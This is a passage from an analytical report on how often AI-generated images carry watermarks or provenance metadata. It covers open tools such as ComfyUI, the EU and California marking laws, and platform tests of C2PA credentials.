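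The audit probably missed some marks. Providers may use undisclosed watermarks that no public detector can read, and saving pictures from systems without a download button may have removed metadata. The audit also checked only two pictures per system. It tested early 2025 versions, before the EU's marking rules took effect in August 2026, so hosted services may well do better now.

The audit also counts systems, not pictures. The largest services are mostly in the end-to-end group, where eight in ten marked their output. If that group made 80% of all the pictures, and the pictures were spread evenly within each group, $d$ would be about 0.7:

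$$0.8 \times \frac{8}{10} + 0.2 \times \frac{11}{40} \approx 0.70$$

Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that the large providers do better because many of them also run social networks or search engines, and they gain from keeping unlabelled AI pictures out of their platforms and training data. The maintainers of an open interface do not run such businesses, so they lack this incentive.

### ComfyUI's metadata and the Truffle Security scan

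ComfyUI still writes plain metadata by default, probably because its users want to restore their workflows. According to ComfyUI, its standard components for saving files write the workflow into still images, animated images and videos.

The program is also very popular, with about 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub when Marshall scanned Discord for the security company Truffle Security. It had about 150,000 by December 2026, according to the project's home page, Comfy's *Professional Control of Visual AI*. Stars are bookmarks, so they show that many people have heard of the program, but not how many use it or how many pictures they make.

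The pictures with ComfyUI metadata were 6.4% of the 2.49 million images in Marshall's scan, but $k$ could be much higher because many of the images may have come from other tools. Let $s$ be the share of all the images that people made with ComfyUI. Then the share of ComfyUI pictures that still had their metadata is

$$k \times p = \frac{0.064}{s}$$

If half of the images came from ComfyUI, only 13% of those had kept their metadata. The figure is 32% if one in five did and 64% if one in ten did, and the scan can't show which share is correct. It also looked for metadata only in PNG files, so a ComfyUI image converted to JPEG counts as having lost its mark.

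These ten communities also consisted of enthusiasts, some of whom presumably left the metadata in so that others could copy their workflows. Marshall's figures therefore probably overstate how often ComfyUI users elsewhere leave it in, and they include little or no information about people trying to hide.

The 681 pictures that contained working API keys, which act as passwords, are better evidence of inattention, because the keys' owners had a financial reason to remove the metadata. One key for Google's Gemini service appeared in 49 different pictures, which is hard to explain unless the owner hadn't noticed. But these cases don't show how often people overlook their metadata, because people who noticed and deleted it aren't counted.

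Some people may have tried to hide a key and failed. When a ComfyUI user bypasses a component so that it doesn't run, the "prompt" entry in the saved file leaves that component out, but the "workflow" entry still records everything on the canvas, including any key typed into the bypassed component. ComfyUI's official components mask keys, but many third-party ones do not, and Marshall demonstrated the leak with a set that had more than 138,000 downloads. A careless misuser could make the same kind of mistake by clearing only the parts of the canvas in use. Turning off all metadata or re-saving the picture avoids the problem.

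The metadata can also show how someone prepared to make a picture. One folder path in Marshall's sample contained the user's login name and the name of a person whose photographs the user had apparently used to train an add-on model. People train such add-ons for harmless reasons too, sometimes using photographs of themselves. But if someone made an abusive picture of a real person, a path like that would link the maker's computer to the choice of victim, which the Diffusers watermark couldn't do.

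Like any plain metadata, this evidence would be easy to fake, and ComfyUI's documentation points users to an online editor that can change it. Li found that Microsoft Paint, by contrast, saves its AI-made pictures only in formats that can hold C2PA metadata (PNG, JPEG, GIF and Paint's own format). An open program could impose the same rule, but a fork could remove it.

### Where makers put the default in 2026

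Several AI companies now mark output from their own services but leave marking to users who run the models themselves. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, published on 2 December 2026, is a clear example because the company sells the same technology in several forms.

Marking is always on in Vibe, Mistral's app for the general public. It covers Mistral's own models and the other companies' models it hosts there, except those that transcribe speech or read text from images. Text carries a watermark in its word choice, and files also get signed C2PA metadata where the format allows it.

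Marking is off by default for developers who use Mistral's API or its Studio platform. API customers have to turn it on in every request, while business customers can turn it on for their whole organisation in Studio. Mistral's reason is that some developers will want to apply their own marks later. This is sensible, but if developers respond to defaults as the pension savers did, many who don't object to marking will never turn it on.

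Customers who run Mistral's software on their own computers have the most to do. They have to choose secret values for the watermark, obtain their own signing certificate and keep the keys so they can recognise their marks later. Mistral says this is for security, and it avoids putting one shared key in public code. But because each customer has different secrets, Mistral's public checking page presumably can't read their watermarks. If so, the watermarks add nothing to coverage as defined here, because only the customer can detect them.

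Black Forest Labs similarly leaves any marking duties for self-hosted models to whoever runs them. The code for running its FLUX.2 models at home contains a watermark. The accompanying guide, *FLUX.2*, describes the watermark as "an option" and recommends that users mark their metadata with something like C2PA. This suggests that users have to opt in to marking, and anyone who loads the weights in another interface bypasses the watermark anyway.

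A company can build safeguards into open weights when it considers them important enough. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes extra training that reduced FLUX.2's tendency to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or of children, by 77–98% compared with earlier versions. Because these safeguards are in the weights, they apply in any interface, although the tests did not cover retraining the model to remove them. For provenance, the document lists only metadata on the company's hosted services and links to C2PA in its open repositories.

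This matters because many people use the models. Black Forest Labs says its founders helped create three of the four most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, with more than 400 million downloads combined. Downloads overstate the number of users, for the reasons given earlier for VS Code, but they indicate how far a mark in the weights could spread. Newer models are also easy to run at home. FLUX 3 Image Klein, released in October 2026, needs a graphics card with only 8 GB of memory, according to *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (Dobler, 2026).

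Segmind, which hosts other people's models, calls marking at its own gateway "a roadmap priority" in *AI content transparency is now enforceable* (August 2026). In the meantime, it advises customers to check whether each model they use adds a signature, a watermark, both or neither. EU rules let a provider rely on marks added by the model's developer but still hold the provider responsible, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), so customers may press developers to do more.

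Older programs are unlikely to change. TechTactician's *Automatic1111 Stable Diffusion WebUI All Basic Settings Explained* reports that AUTOMATIC1111's latest release dates from early 2025 and that the program now gets only occasional fixes. A new default would reach its users only if someone wrote it and they installed it. The program can still record how a picture was made by writing the generation settings into PNG files, if that option is on. AUTOMATIC1111's code change *fix disable png info* repaired the off switch, so users who want no metadata can now rely on it.

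The table shows what each tool does by default when people run it themselves. The InvokeAI entry comes from the tool's 2023 documentation and may be out of date.

| Tool | Mark on an ordinary user's output |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's reference script | Watermark |
| Diffusers with SDXL | Watermark, if the user has installed the package |
| AUTOMATIC1111 | No watermark; plain metadata if its setting is on |
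| InvokeAI | No watermark |
| ComfyUI | Plain metadata |
| FLUX.2 code | Watermark available as an option |
| Mistral software on the customer's computers | None until the customer sets up keys and a certificate |

### Estimates of $d$

If tool $t$ makes a share $s_t$ of all outputs, and $m_t$ is the share of its outputs that it marks by default, then

$$d = \sum_t s_t \, m_t$$

The table above gives some idea of $m_t$, but nobody seems to have good data on $s_t$, because programs that run offline don't report how many pictures they make.

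Suppose that ComfyUI makes 60% of the pictures people generate at home, AUTOMATIC1111 20% and Diffusers scripts 10%, and tools that add no mark make the rest. Suppose also that AUTOMATIC1111's metadata setting is on and that half of the Diffusers pictures come from users who have the watermarking package and an SDXL model. Then $d$ is 0.8 for plain metadata and 0.05 for watermarks. These shares are invented, but the gap would remain under any plausible figures, because the most popular interface writes metadata by default and adds a watermark only through add-ons.

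The ranges below allow for other reasonable guesses about the shares.

| Outputs | Kind of mark | Estimated $d$ | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures made at home with open tools | Plain metadata | 0.6–0.9 | ComfyUI's default |
| Pictures made at home with open tools | Watermark | 0.02–0.15 | Optional or conditional in most tools |
| Pictures made at home with open tools | Signed metadata | Below 0.01 | Users have to install an add-on and obtain a certificate |
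| Text from open models on users' own computers | Watermark | Below 0.05 | Users have to set it up |
| Pictures from large hosted services | Any | 0.7–0.95 | 8 of 10 end-to-end providers in the Maastricht audit, before the EU rules applied |

The estimate for text is the least certain because it generalises from Mistral to other developers. The upper end for hosted services assumes that the new rules have had some effect.

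For open tools, the choice is therefore between a weak mark on most pictures and a stronger one on very few. With the illustrative shares and $k = 0.95$, coverage for indifferent users is $0.76p$ for plain metadata and about $0.05p$ for watermarks, so metadata covers 16 times as much at the same $p$. Plain metadata that survived distribution in only one file in 16 would provide as much coverage as watermarks that survived in every file. This comparison does not account for how easily someone could forge the metadata, which matters more to an investigator than to a platform that labels pictures.

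The low figure for watermarks also means that determined misusers rarely have a watermark to evade. Someone who picked a home tool at random, weighted by the illustrative shares, would get pictures without a watermark 95% of the time. The effort needed to remove a watermark would matter only in the other 5% of cases.

ComfyUI could change this more than any other project. If it added a default watermark, $d$ for watermarks would rise from 0.05 to 0.65 with the illustrative shares. Before any losses in distribution, coverage would rise from about 5% to 62% among indifferent users, and from 0.1% to 1.3% among determined misusers who leave 2% of their marks in place. But unlike the metadata, a watermark would not benefit ComfyUI's users. SDXL users complained about noise in their pictures, and InvokeAI listed lower quality as a possible drawback. If people could see the watermark, ComfyUI's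 maintainers would be tempted to drop it, as AUTOMATIC1111 was.

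## What the law asks of open tools

Maintainers of open image generators gain little from adding a watermark, which is one reason few do. Since August 2026, the European Union and California have required many of them to add a mark. Neither law has a general exemption for open-source software, but both apply to generation *systems*, and users often get an open tool in parts from several suppliers.

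### Article 50(2) and the missing provider

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Files generated before August need no mark.

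The Act exempts most open-source systems, but not from Article 50. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, someone who releases only a model, a code library or another open-source component has no duty to mark anything. The Commission still encourages model makers to build in marks, so that the makers of complete systems can rely on them.

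This creates a gap for pictures like harbour.png. The company that published the weights released only a model. The makers of ComfyUI could argue that their program is a component too, since it can't generate anything until the user adds a model. If they are right, only the user has put together a complete system, and it would be odd to treat a hobbyist as a provider. Nobody would then have a duty to mark the picture.

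An authority could reply that ComfyUI does everything except supply the weights, and that the Commission excludes only components that do not amount to an AI system "in part or in whole". This reply seems stronger for programs that offer to download a model for the user. Whether ComfyUI counts as an AI system matters because a default watermark in it would raise $d$ for home-made pictures more than any other single change.

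The Act's definition of a provider is otherwise broad, and includes individuals, people outside the EU and people who give their software away. A company that modifies somebody else's system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system, so it would be breaking the law if it released a fork without the marking code. A hobbyist who did the same might not be, because the Act defines supplying a system on the market, even for free, as something done in the course of a commercial activity.

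Users have fewer duties than providers. Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes must disclose that AI made them, but people acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt. The Commission's examples of exempt users include a private person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money this way counts as a professional, so a person who makes a living from deepfake fraud is technically required to label the fakes. Other laws still apply whether or not the user is exempt.

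### Whether an off switch complies

It isn't clear that Article 50(2) allows a mark that users can turn off. The Commission expects people who see a system's output to be able to learn its origin for as long as the system is in use, whoever is using it. A provider who ships a checkbox that disables the mark will find it hard to argue that the system ensures marking. A provider whose users have to edit the source code to remove the mark has a better argument, because the system as released did mark its output.

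The law therefore probably pushes maintainers to remove the switch. That would raise $k_g$ a little among casual evaders, who would have to find a fork instead of changing a setting. But some people who have innocent reasons to turn the mark off might also move to forks and miss the maintainers' security fixes.

### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026), which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support. It calls for signatories to mark images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF with at least two layers, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither.

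ComfyUI's plain metadata would satisfy neither layer. The Commission accepts metadata on its own only in narrow cases, such as a car navigation system that keeps its output inside the vehicle.

The Code makes two allowances for software that people run themselves. The first concerns signing keys. Signatories must keep their private keys confidential, except where the setting does not permit it, "for example in a local deployment scenario". Maintainers therefore don't have to hide a key on the user's own PC, which would be impossible. But a signature made with an exposed key would probably rate as "valid" and not "trusted". It could satisfy the Code and still provide almost no evidence of who made a file.

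The second allowance relaxes the rule on removing marks. Signatories must forbid users, in their terms or documentation, to deliberately remove or tamper with metadata marks. Open-source releases need only a note in the documentation that describes leaving the marks alone as good practice. A ban would conflict with licences that let people change the software as they wish. The note will not restrain determined misusers and may alert a few of them to the marks. Signatories also promise not to offer or promote tools whose purpose is to get around the marks.

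Detection may be a bigger burden for small projects than marking. Each signatory must provide a free way to detect every mark it uses, though services with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use. A project can publish its detector as software, but an attacker could then keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. The Code therefore lets signatories restrict access to the detector, but in practice this means somebody has to run a server. A volunteer project would do better to use a third party's watermark and detector, which the Code permits.

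By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier for a checker to find the right detector. They can use a shared access method, a public signpost inside the file, a joint detector or something comparable. The signpost suits open tools best because it works offline, but a forger could copy it into a photograph.

Under the Code, signatories should make watermarks that withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, and should also test them against deliberate removal. The Commission does not lower the standard of technical feasibility for providers with few resources, but it judges feasibility within the "specific technical architecture and operational environment". Users of an open tool can delete the code that writes the watermark, and no watermark written by that code can prevent this. A maintainer whose watermark survives ordinary handling therefore probably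 complies, at least until watermarks built into a model's weights become reliable enough for authorities to expect them.

None of these rules is meant to identify the user. The Code encourages signatories to record the system's name, the company's name and the time of creation, which would show what tool made a file. But the Commission states that marking focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This would protect someone like the filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario, but even full compliance would rarely lead an investigator to a person.

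### Who has signed

The Code is voluntary, and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, will review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. As of 18 November, the Code had 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section for providers (European Commission, 2026).

Several companies that publish open models are among them, including Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Meta, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Cohere. Bria.ai, which makes image models, and Resemble.ai, which makes synthetic voices, are also on the list. Stability AI, Alibaba and Tencent, whose models many people run at home, are not. Hugging Face, Comfy (the company behind ComfyUI) and Civitai (a site where hobbyists share image models and add-ons) are not on it either.

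A company that has not signed the Code can still comply with the law, and its tools may still mark their output. It has to show compliance in some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and the Commission expects authorities to ask it for more information. Signatories may also offer downloadable models that produce unmarked pictures. Black Forest Labs signed, but it leaves the marking of self-hosted models to their users. Model makers can choose whether to apply the Code to their models.

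The rules are also too new for anyone to have good figures on their effect, and the Maastricht audit predates them.

### California's broader definition

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50(2). It originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, which would have spared nearly all volunteer projects, but an amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September. According to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the law now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generation system that is publicly accessible in California.

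These providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. It must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. It must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Providers must offer a free tool that reads the disclosure. The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a developer's commentary on the bill, highlights a late addition that lets providers link to a compatible third-party tool, so a small project need not run its own indefinitely.

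The original Act's licensing rule was hard to reconcile with open source. Providers had to require licensees by contract to keep the marking capability, and had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee had disabled it. Ordinary open-source licences let recipients modify the code and do not let the author revoke permission because they dislike a modification.

SB 1000 replaced this with a system of notices. A provider who knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and distributing it, and must report back. If the licensee doesn't, the provider reports the matter to California's Attorney General. Providers have no duty to look for violations.

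A maintainer who learns of a popular fork that lacks marking can therefore send its author a notice and keep the open licence intact. Nothing happens to an anonymous person who deletes the marking code at home, because the maintainer doesn't know who they are.

Open-source organisations disagreed about SB 1000. A Senate committee's April analysis, published by the California Legislature, recorded no timely opposition to the bill. By July, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), a non-profit that defends free software, GitHub, Mozilla and other organisations had told senators that part of the bill conflicted with core principles of open-source licences. The Conservancy disputed that claim in a template letter for Californians to send to their senators.

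The licence objection is strong against the 2024 wording but much weaker against the notice system. An open-source licence gives permission under copyright law, but has never guaranteed that every modified version is legal to distribute. A better objection is practical, since a person who maintains a free program in the evenings now has legal deadlines measured in hours and could owe $5,000 for each day of non-compliance, or about $1.8 million for a year.

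### Rules for hosting sites

California goes further than the EU's Article 50 by regulating the sites that distribute open tools. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers the source code or model weights of generation systems for download must not knowingly make available a system that does not place the required disclosures. Under Article 50, a hosting site that runs an app under its own name may be that app's provider, but it has no marking duty for other people's software that it only lists.

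The main argument for regulating hosting sites is that one altered copy of a model can serve everyone who downloads it. Most of that sharing happens on a few sites, which have known owners and staff who already moderate uploads. Delisting unmarked versions wouldn't stop a determined misuser, who can get a copy elsewhere, but it might stop people who only install what is easy to find.

Delisting unmarked forks from well-known sites could bring a worthwhile gain. Suppose casual evaders leave 35% of their marks in place, and 40% of the lost marks are lost through those forks. If delisting prevented half of these losses, casual evaders' $k_g$ would rise from 0.35 to 0.48, and harm-weighted coverage in the worked example would rise from 5.9% to 7.1%. The 40% and the half are guesses, and the example's $d$ of 0.6 is far too high for watermarks in today's open tools.

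The rule is hard to apply mainly because disclosures usually come from the pipeline code, not the weights. A strict reading would bar hosting sites from offering Californians almost every open image model, because very few have a mark in their weights. A loose reading would let a site list any model that comes with a sample script that adds a mark, even though most people will run the weights in another interface. The definition of a hosting site mentions weights, so legislators probably meant the rule to cover them. Sites may well end up asking uploaders to declare that their models comply.

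Such declarations would give a site some protection, because the rule applies only to what the site knowingly makes available. A complaint about a particular model would presumably remove that protection. Sites could then choose to delist a model rather than pay to investigate it, and old research code and abandoned projects would be especially vulnerable because nobody is left to update them. Hosting sites face less financial risk than providers. The 2025 text sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation for everyone but counts each day as a separate violation only for providers, large platforms and makers of recording devices.

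The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025), describes an earlier version of the bill that covered sites making systems available for use and banned software designed primarily to remove hidden disclosures. The Consumer Technology Association objected that the bill would "legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available", which is still a fair description of open image generators. The final text dropped the ban on removal software. From January, a hosting site may therefore have to delist an image generator that doesn't mark its output, but it can still offer software that removes the marks from other images.

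From the same date, California also requires large platforms not to knowingly strip standard provenance data from files people upload, to the extent technically feasible. The EU only encourages this.

### China's rules for services and uploaders

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They require online services to add visible labels to many kinds of AI-generated content and to put a hidden label in the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a number identifying the content. App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

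China's Measures have no special rule for open releases. They place the labelling duty on services offered to the public, so a person who runs an Alibaba model at home has no service provider to do the labelling. Unlike the EU and California, China also requires ordinary users to declare AI-made content when they post it. The Measures also forbid anyone to remove or forge labels maliciously, or to supply tools for doing so. These rules apply to misusers, but enforcing them against someone working offline depends on the authorities identifying that person by other means.

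### Which actors the rules can reach

The table sets out the position in the EU and California. Some entries are interpretations that no court has tested.

| Actor | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of an app built on an open model | Must mark | Must mark, except text |
| Maintainer of a complete open generator | Must mark if the release is commercial activity | Must mark, except text |
| Maintainer of an interface without weights | Unclear | Probably must mark, except text |
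| Publisher of weights alone | Encouraged to mark | Probably covered |
| Publisher of a fork | Same as for the original maintainer | Same, and may receive a 96-hour notice |
| Hosting site | No duty for what it lists | Must not knowingly offer unmarked systems from January 2027 |
| Person who changes a private copy | No marking duty | No marking duty if nobody else can access it |

App makers are the easiest to enforce against because they have names, customers and revenue. In the Maastricht audit, 21 of the 30 services built on other companies' models had no detectable or documented mark, so enforcement against them could raise $d$ considerably. Enforcement against volunteer maintainers is harder. The EU can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for small companies the limit is the lower of the two. But 3% of turnover means little to a project without revenue,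 and a pseudonymous developer in another country may never receive notice of a fine.

The law can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. The December deadline required providers to make existing systems comply, but a provider can't change a program on somebody else's disk, and old versions work offline for as long as the hardware does. AUTOMATIC1111's users, for example, will probably go on making pictures without a watermark, and many home computers hold Stable Diffusion's unmarked weights. Most people who don't care about watermarks will probably stop using these older tools as newer models improve, but a determined misuser can keep a copy.

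## What platforms do to marks: the C2PA record

Most people see pictures on platforms that have rewritten the files, so a tool may mark every picture, as the law now often requires, without the marks reaching viewers. In the coverage formula, $p$ is the share of marks that survive on platforms. Most of the evidence on $p$ concerns C2PA credentials, which the largest AI companies and platforms have adopted as a common standard.

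### Why resizing destroys a manifest

Websites rarely send visitors the uploaded file. They make several smaller copies to suit phones and laptops, often in a format that loads faster. Like any re-saved picture, each copy has no manifest unless the service's code adds one. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), a blog post by a supporter of the standard, gives the example of a photograph whose small version on the page has no credentials, although the larger version that opens with a click does.

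A service that resizes a picture has to keep the old manifest as a record of the picture's history and sign a new entry describing its own changes. If it only copied the old manifest into the new file, the manifest's hash would not match the resized picture.

Cloudflare, which delivers content for many other websites, offers a setting that preserves an image's credentials. Suppose a website owner uploads a signed copy of harbour.png that is 4,000 pixels wide, and Cloudflare sends visitors an 800-pixel copy in another format. According to Cloudflare's *Preserve Content Credentials*, the copy will contain the original credentials plus signed entries for the resizing and the conversion. A checker can verify Cloudflare's signature on the small copy, but without the large image it can't confirm Cloudflare's claim that one was made from the other.

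Cloudflare's Content Credentials setting appears to be off by default, since the documentation tells customers how to turn it on for their account. When it launched, the photography site PetaPixel ran the headline *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025). The 20% is Cloudflare's reach, but the setting affects only images delivered through one Cloudflare product by customers who have enabled it. If 10% of customers did so, the share would be 2% at most. The pension studies suggest that many customers will never touch the setting, especially as few of their visitors would notice the difference.

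Cloudflare's treatment of other metadata is worse for open tools. Unless the customer chooses otherwise, Cloudflare discards everything except a picture's copyright tag and, if the Content Credentials setting is on, its Content Credentials. ComfyUI's plain metadata would therefore be lost whether that setting was on or off.

### Upload tests from October 2025 to September 2026

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes the simplest test. Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. No platform kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to click to open. One clip isn't enough to estimate how often platforms label synthetic video, but the loss of the credentials on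 all eight is a clear result.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a much larger test at about the same time. It published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. Pinterest labelled the largest share of images, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

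Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its report, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the files, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The result also depended on the upload device.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains the news industry's photo metadata standards, explained some of the failures in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. Instagram seemed to look for a plain metadata tag and ignore C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest looked for both, but recognised OpenAI's C2PA records and missed Google's, which were more complex. Meta's own generator wrote only the plain tag. A picture could therefore have a valid mark and get no label because the platform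 was looking for a different kind.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test, by the three researchers behind the Maastricht audit and two colleagues. On 21 September 2026, they asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could produce only one of these, so they had 17 files. They uploaded each file to Instagram, TikTok and X from an empty account, and the eight videos to YouTube as well, then checked for labels after 24 hours.

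The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8.

| Tool | Marks in the new files | Uploads that got a label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C2PA, watermark | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | C2PA | 6 of 7 |
| CapCut | C2PA | 5 of 7 |
| Adobe Firefly | C2PA | 4 of 7 |
| OpenAI | C2PA, watermark in the image | 4 of 7 |
| Runway | C2PA, watermark | 2 of 3 |
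| HappyHorse | Plain metadata | 3 of 4 |
| Meta AI | Plain metadata | 2 of 3 |
| Kling AI | Plain metadata | 1 of 7 |
| Luma | Visible logo only | 2 of 7 |

Platforms labeled 28 of 38 uploads that had C2PA credentials (74%) and 6 of 14 that had only plain metadata (43%). The gap is in the expected direction, but the samples are small and the tools differ in other ways. Luma's files had no machine-readable mark but still received two labels, which suggests that some platforms also use their own detection methods.

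Platforms seem to have improved over the year. Instagram labelled every file from Grok, Gemini and OpenAI in September, so it has probably started to read C2PA. TikTok and YouTube say they read C2PA, but neither labelled either of OpenAI's files. The four tests also used different tools and platforms, so the real change may be larger or smaller than the rise from 33% in Indicator's first audit to 61%.

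### Losses before the upload

All these tests probably overstate $p$, because the testers made sure the files they uploaded still had their marks. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI-made video to a laptop before posting it on another platform removed the metadata that many services rely on, as did cropping the video. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that Sora's download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking on the video and choosing "Save as" produced a file without any.

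An indifferent user could easily do any of these things without knowing the file was marked. If 70% of files reached the platform with their credentials intact, a labelling rate of 74% would fall to 52%.

### The label and the file

When a platform reads a mark and shows a label, the viewer learns that the picture is AI-made even if the platform then deletes the mark. But anyone who saves the picture and posts it elsewhere has an unmarked file, and an investigator who downloads it can't see which tool made it. So $p$ has two values, one for labels and one for marks that stay in the file.

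The second value is close to zero for most metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it and found that most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read. These tools look for Google's SynthID watermark, so the watermarks had survived and the metadata had not. OpenAI had anticipated this. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company added SynthID to its images because uploads, resizing and screenshots can all remove C2PA metadata.

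TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the files people download, as metadata and as a C2PA credential. YouTube did so for some files. Later platforms could read the new credential, so it partly substitutes for the original, but it may not show which tool made the picture.

Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but some use it only internally. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms show validated C2PA records by default and let users download the full details, including which parts of the picture someone edited.

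Users may not see an AI label even when a platform adds one. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts in August 2026 and found that 60% of the AI labels on Instagram were visible without opening the post's description, compared with 82% on YouTube and all of them on TikTok and X.

### Labels on real posts

Tests that use files known to carry marks leave out files that were never marked or had their marks removed. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also examined other people's posts, most of which they found by searching for words such as "war", "police" and "migrants". They classified a random sample of 500 posts by hand. In the 400 posts from these searches, they identified 43 deepfakes, 14 of which (33%) had an AI label. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

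This is roughly an end-to-end measure of coverage, since it depends on whether the tool marked the file, the user left the mark alone and the platform read it. It slightly overstates coverage because users can add labels themselves. On Instagram and TikTok, about 40% of all AI labels came from the people who posted. If the same were true of these 14, only about 8 of the 43 deepfakes, or 20%, would have been labeled because of a mark or the platform's own detection.

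With a sample of 43, the true labelling rate could be from about 20% to 48%. The researchers also counted a post as AI-made only if they could see clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. They could not tell which tools people had used, so the figure covers hosted and open tools together.

Deepfakes found by searching for words like "deepfake" and "madewithai" were more likely to have a label. People who advertise that they used AI have little reason to strip a mark, and they may also be more willing to add a label themselves. The pattern fits the argument that $k_g$ differs between groups, but the study could not separate these two explanations.

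### Cameras, phones and the Nikon certificates

Some devices also use C2PA to sign genuine photographs. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* presents Google's Pixel 10, which has credentials built in, as the phone that brought the technology to millions of ordinary people. It also mentions Sony's PXW-Z300, a video camera for professionals.

Not every device signs by default. When Nikon added C2PA to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, photographers had to request a certificate through the company's cloud service and load it onto the camera. Nikon confirmed a security problem on 4 September.

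The false signature described earlier relied on the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. Horshack first used this mode to sign a picture from a camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel reported that Horshack later took an AI-made picture of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw format, grafted it onto a file from a second camera and used the same mode to get it signed.

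The fake pictures could still pass after Nikon revoked the certificates because the available checking tools did not test for revocation by default, although the open-source C2PA code could do so. The pictures failed when Horshack forced the test, and Horshack asked the developers of one of the tools to run it by default.

### How many pictures have credentials, and how many people check

The best measurement of credentials in circulation comes from news sites. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) collects images from several hundred news publishers every month and checks their metadata. In November 2026, about 40 of 7,350 images from 477 sites (0.54%) had C2PA credentials. The share was 0.22% in July (15 of 6,845 images) and 0.09% in May, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026).

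Only 9.9% of the images in the November crawl had any of the older IPTC metadata, such as captions and credits. Agencies usually include this information when they send out news photographs, so its absence suggests that publishing software removes most metadata of every kind. Professional publishers have more reason to keep credits with pictures than a hobbyist's image host does.

FotoForensics, a site where people upload pictures for analysis, finds C2PA in roughly 600 of the 900,000 images it processes each year, or about one in 1,500, according to Goedecke. People tend to submit pictures they already doubt, so the sample represents pictures people want to check rather than the internet as a whole.

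Nobody seems to have published good figures on how many people look at credentials. OpenAI launched a public checking tool in May 2026 and has since extended it to audio, but its announcement does not give usage figures. In the Washington Post's test, viewers had no credentials to inspect. Probably very few ordinary viewers save a file and upload it to a checker, so for most people a mark matters only if the platform turns it into a visible label.

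### A marked file from an open tool

Nearly all the evidence above concerns files from large companies, whose marks the platforms had some reason to support. The three marks on harbour.png would fare differently.

ComfyUI's plain metadata would probably have no effect on a large platform. Platforms look for two standard tags, the IPTC source-type tag and C2PA, and ComfyUI's "prompt" and "workflow" entries are neither. A platform could read these entries with a few lines of code, but none of the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied mentions doing so. Re-encoding would then delete the entries, and the picture would reach viewers without a label or a mark.

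An open-source tool would probably sign its C2PA manifests with a home-made certificate that no trust list includes. The upload tests used certificates from known companies, so they don't show what platforms do with an unknown signer, though a cautious platform would ignore the manifest.

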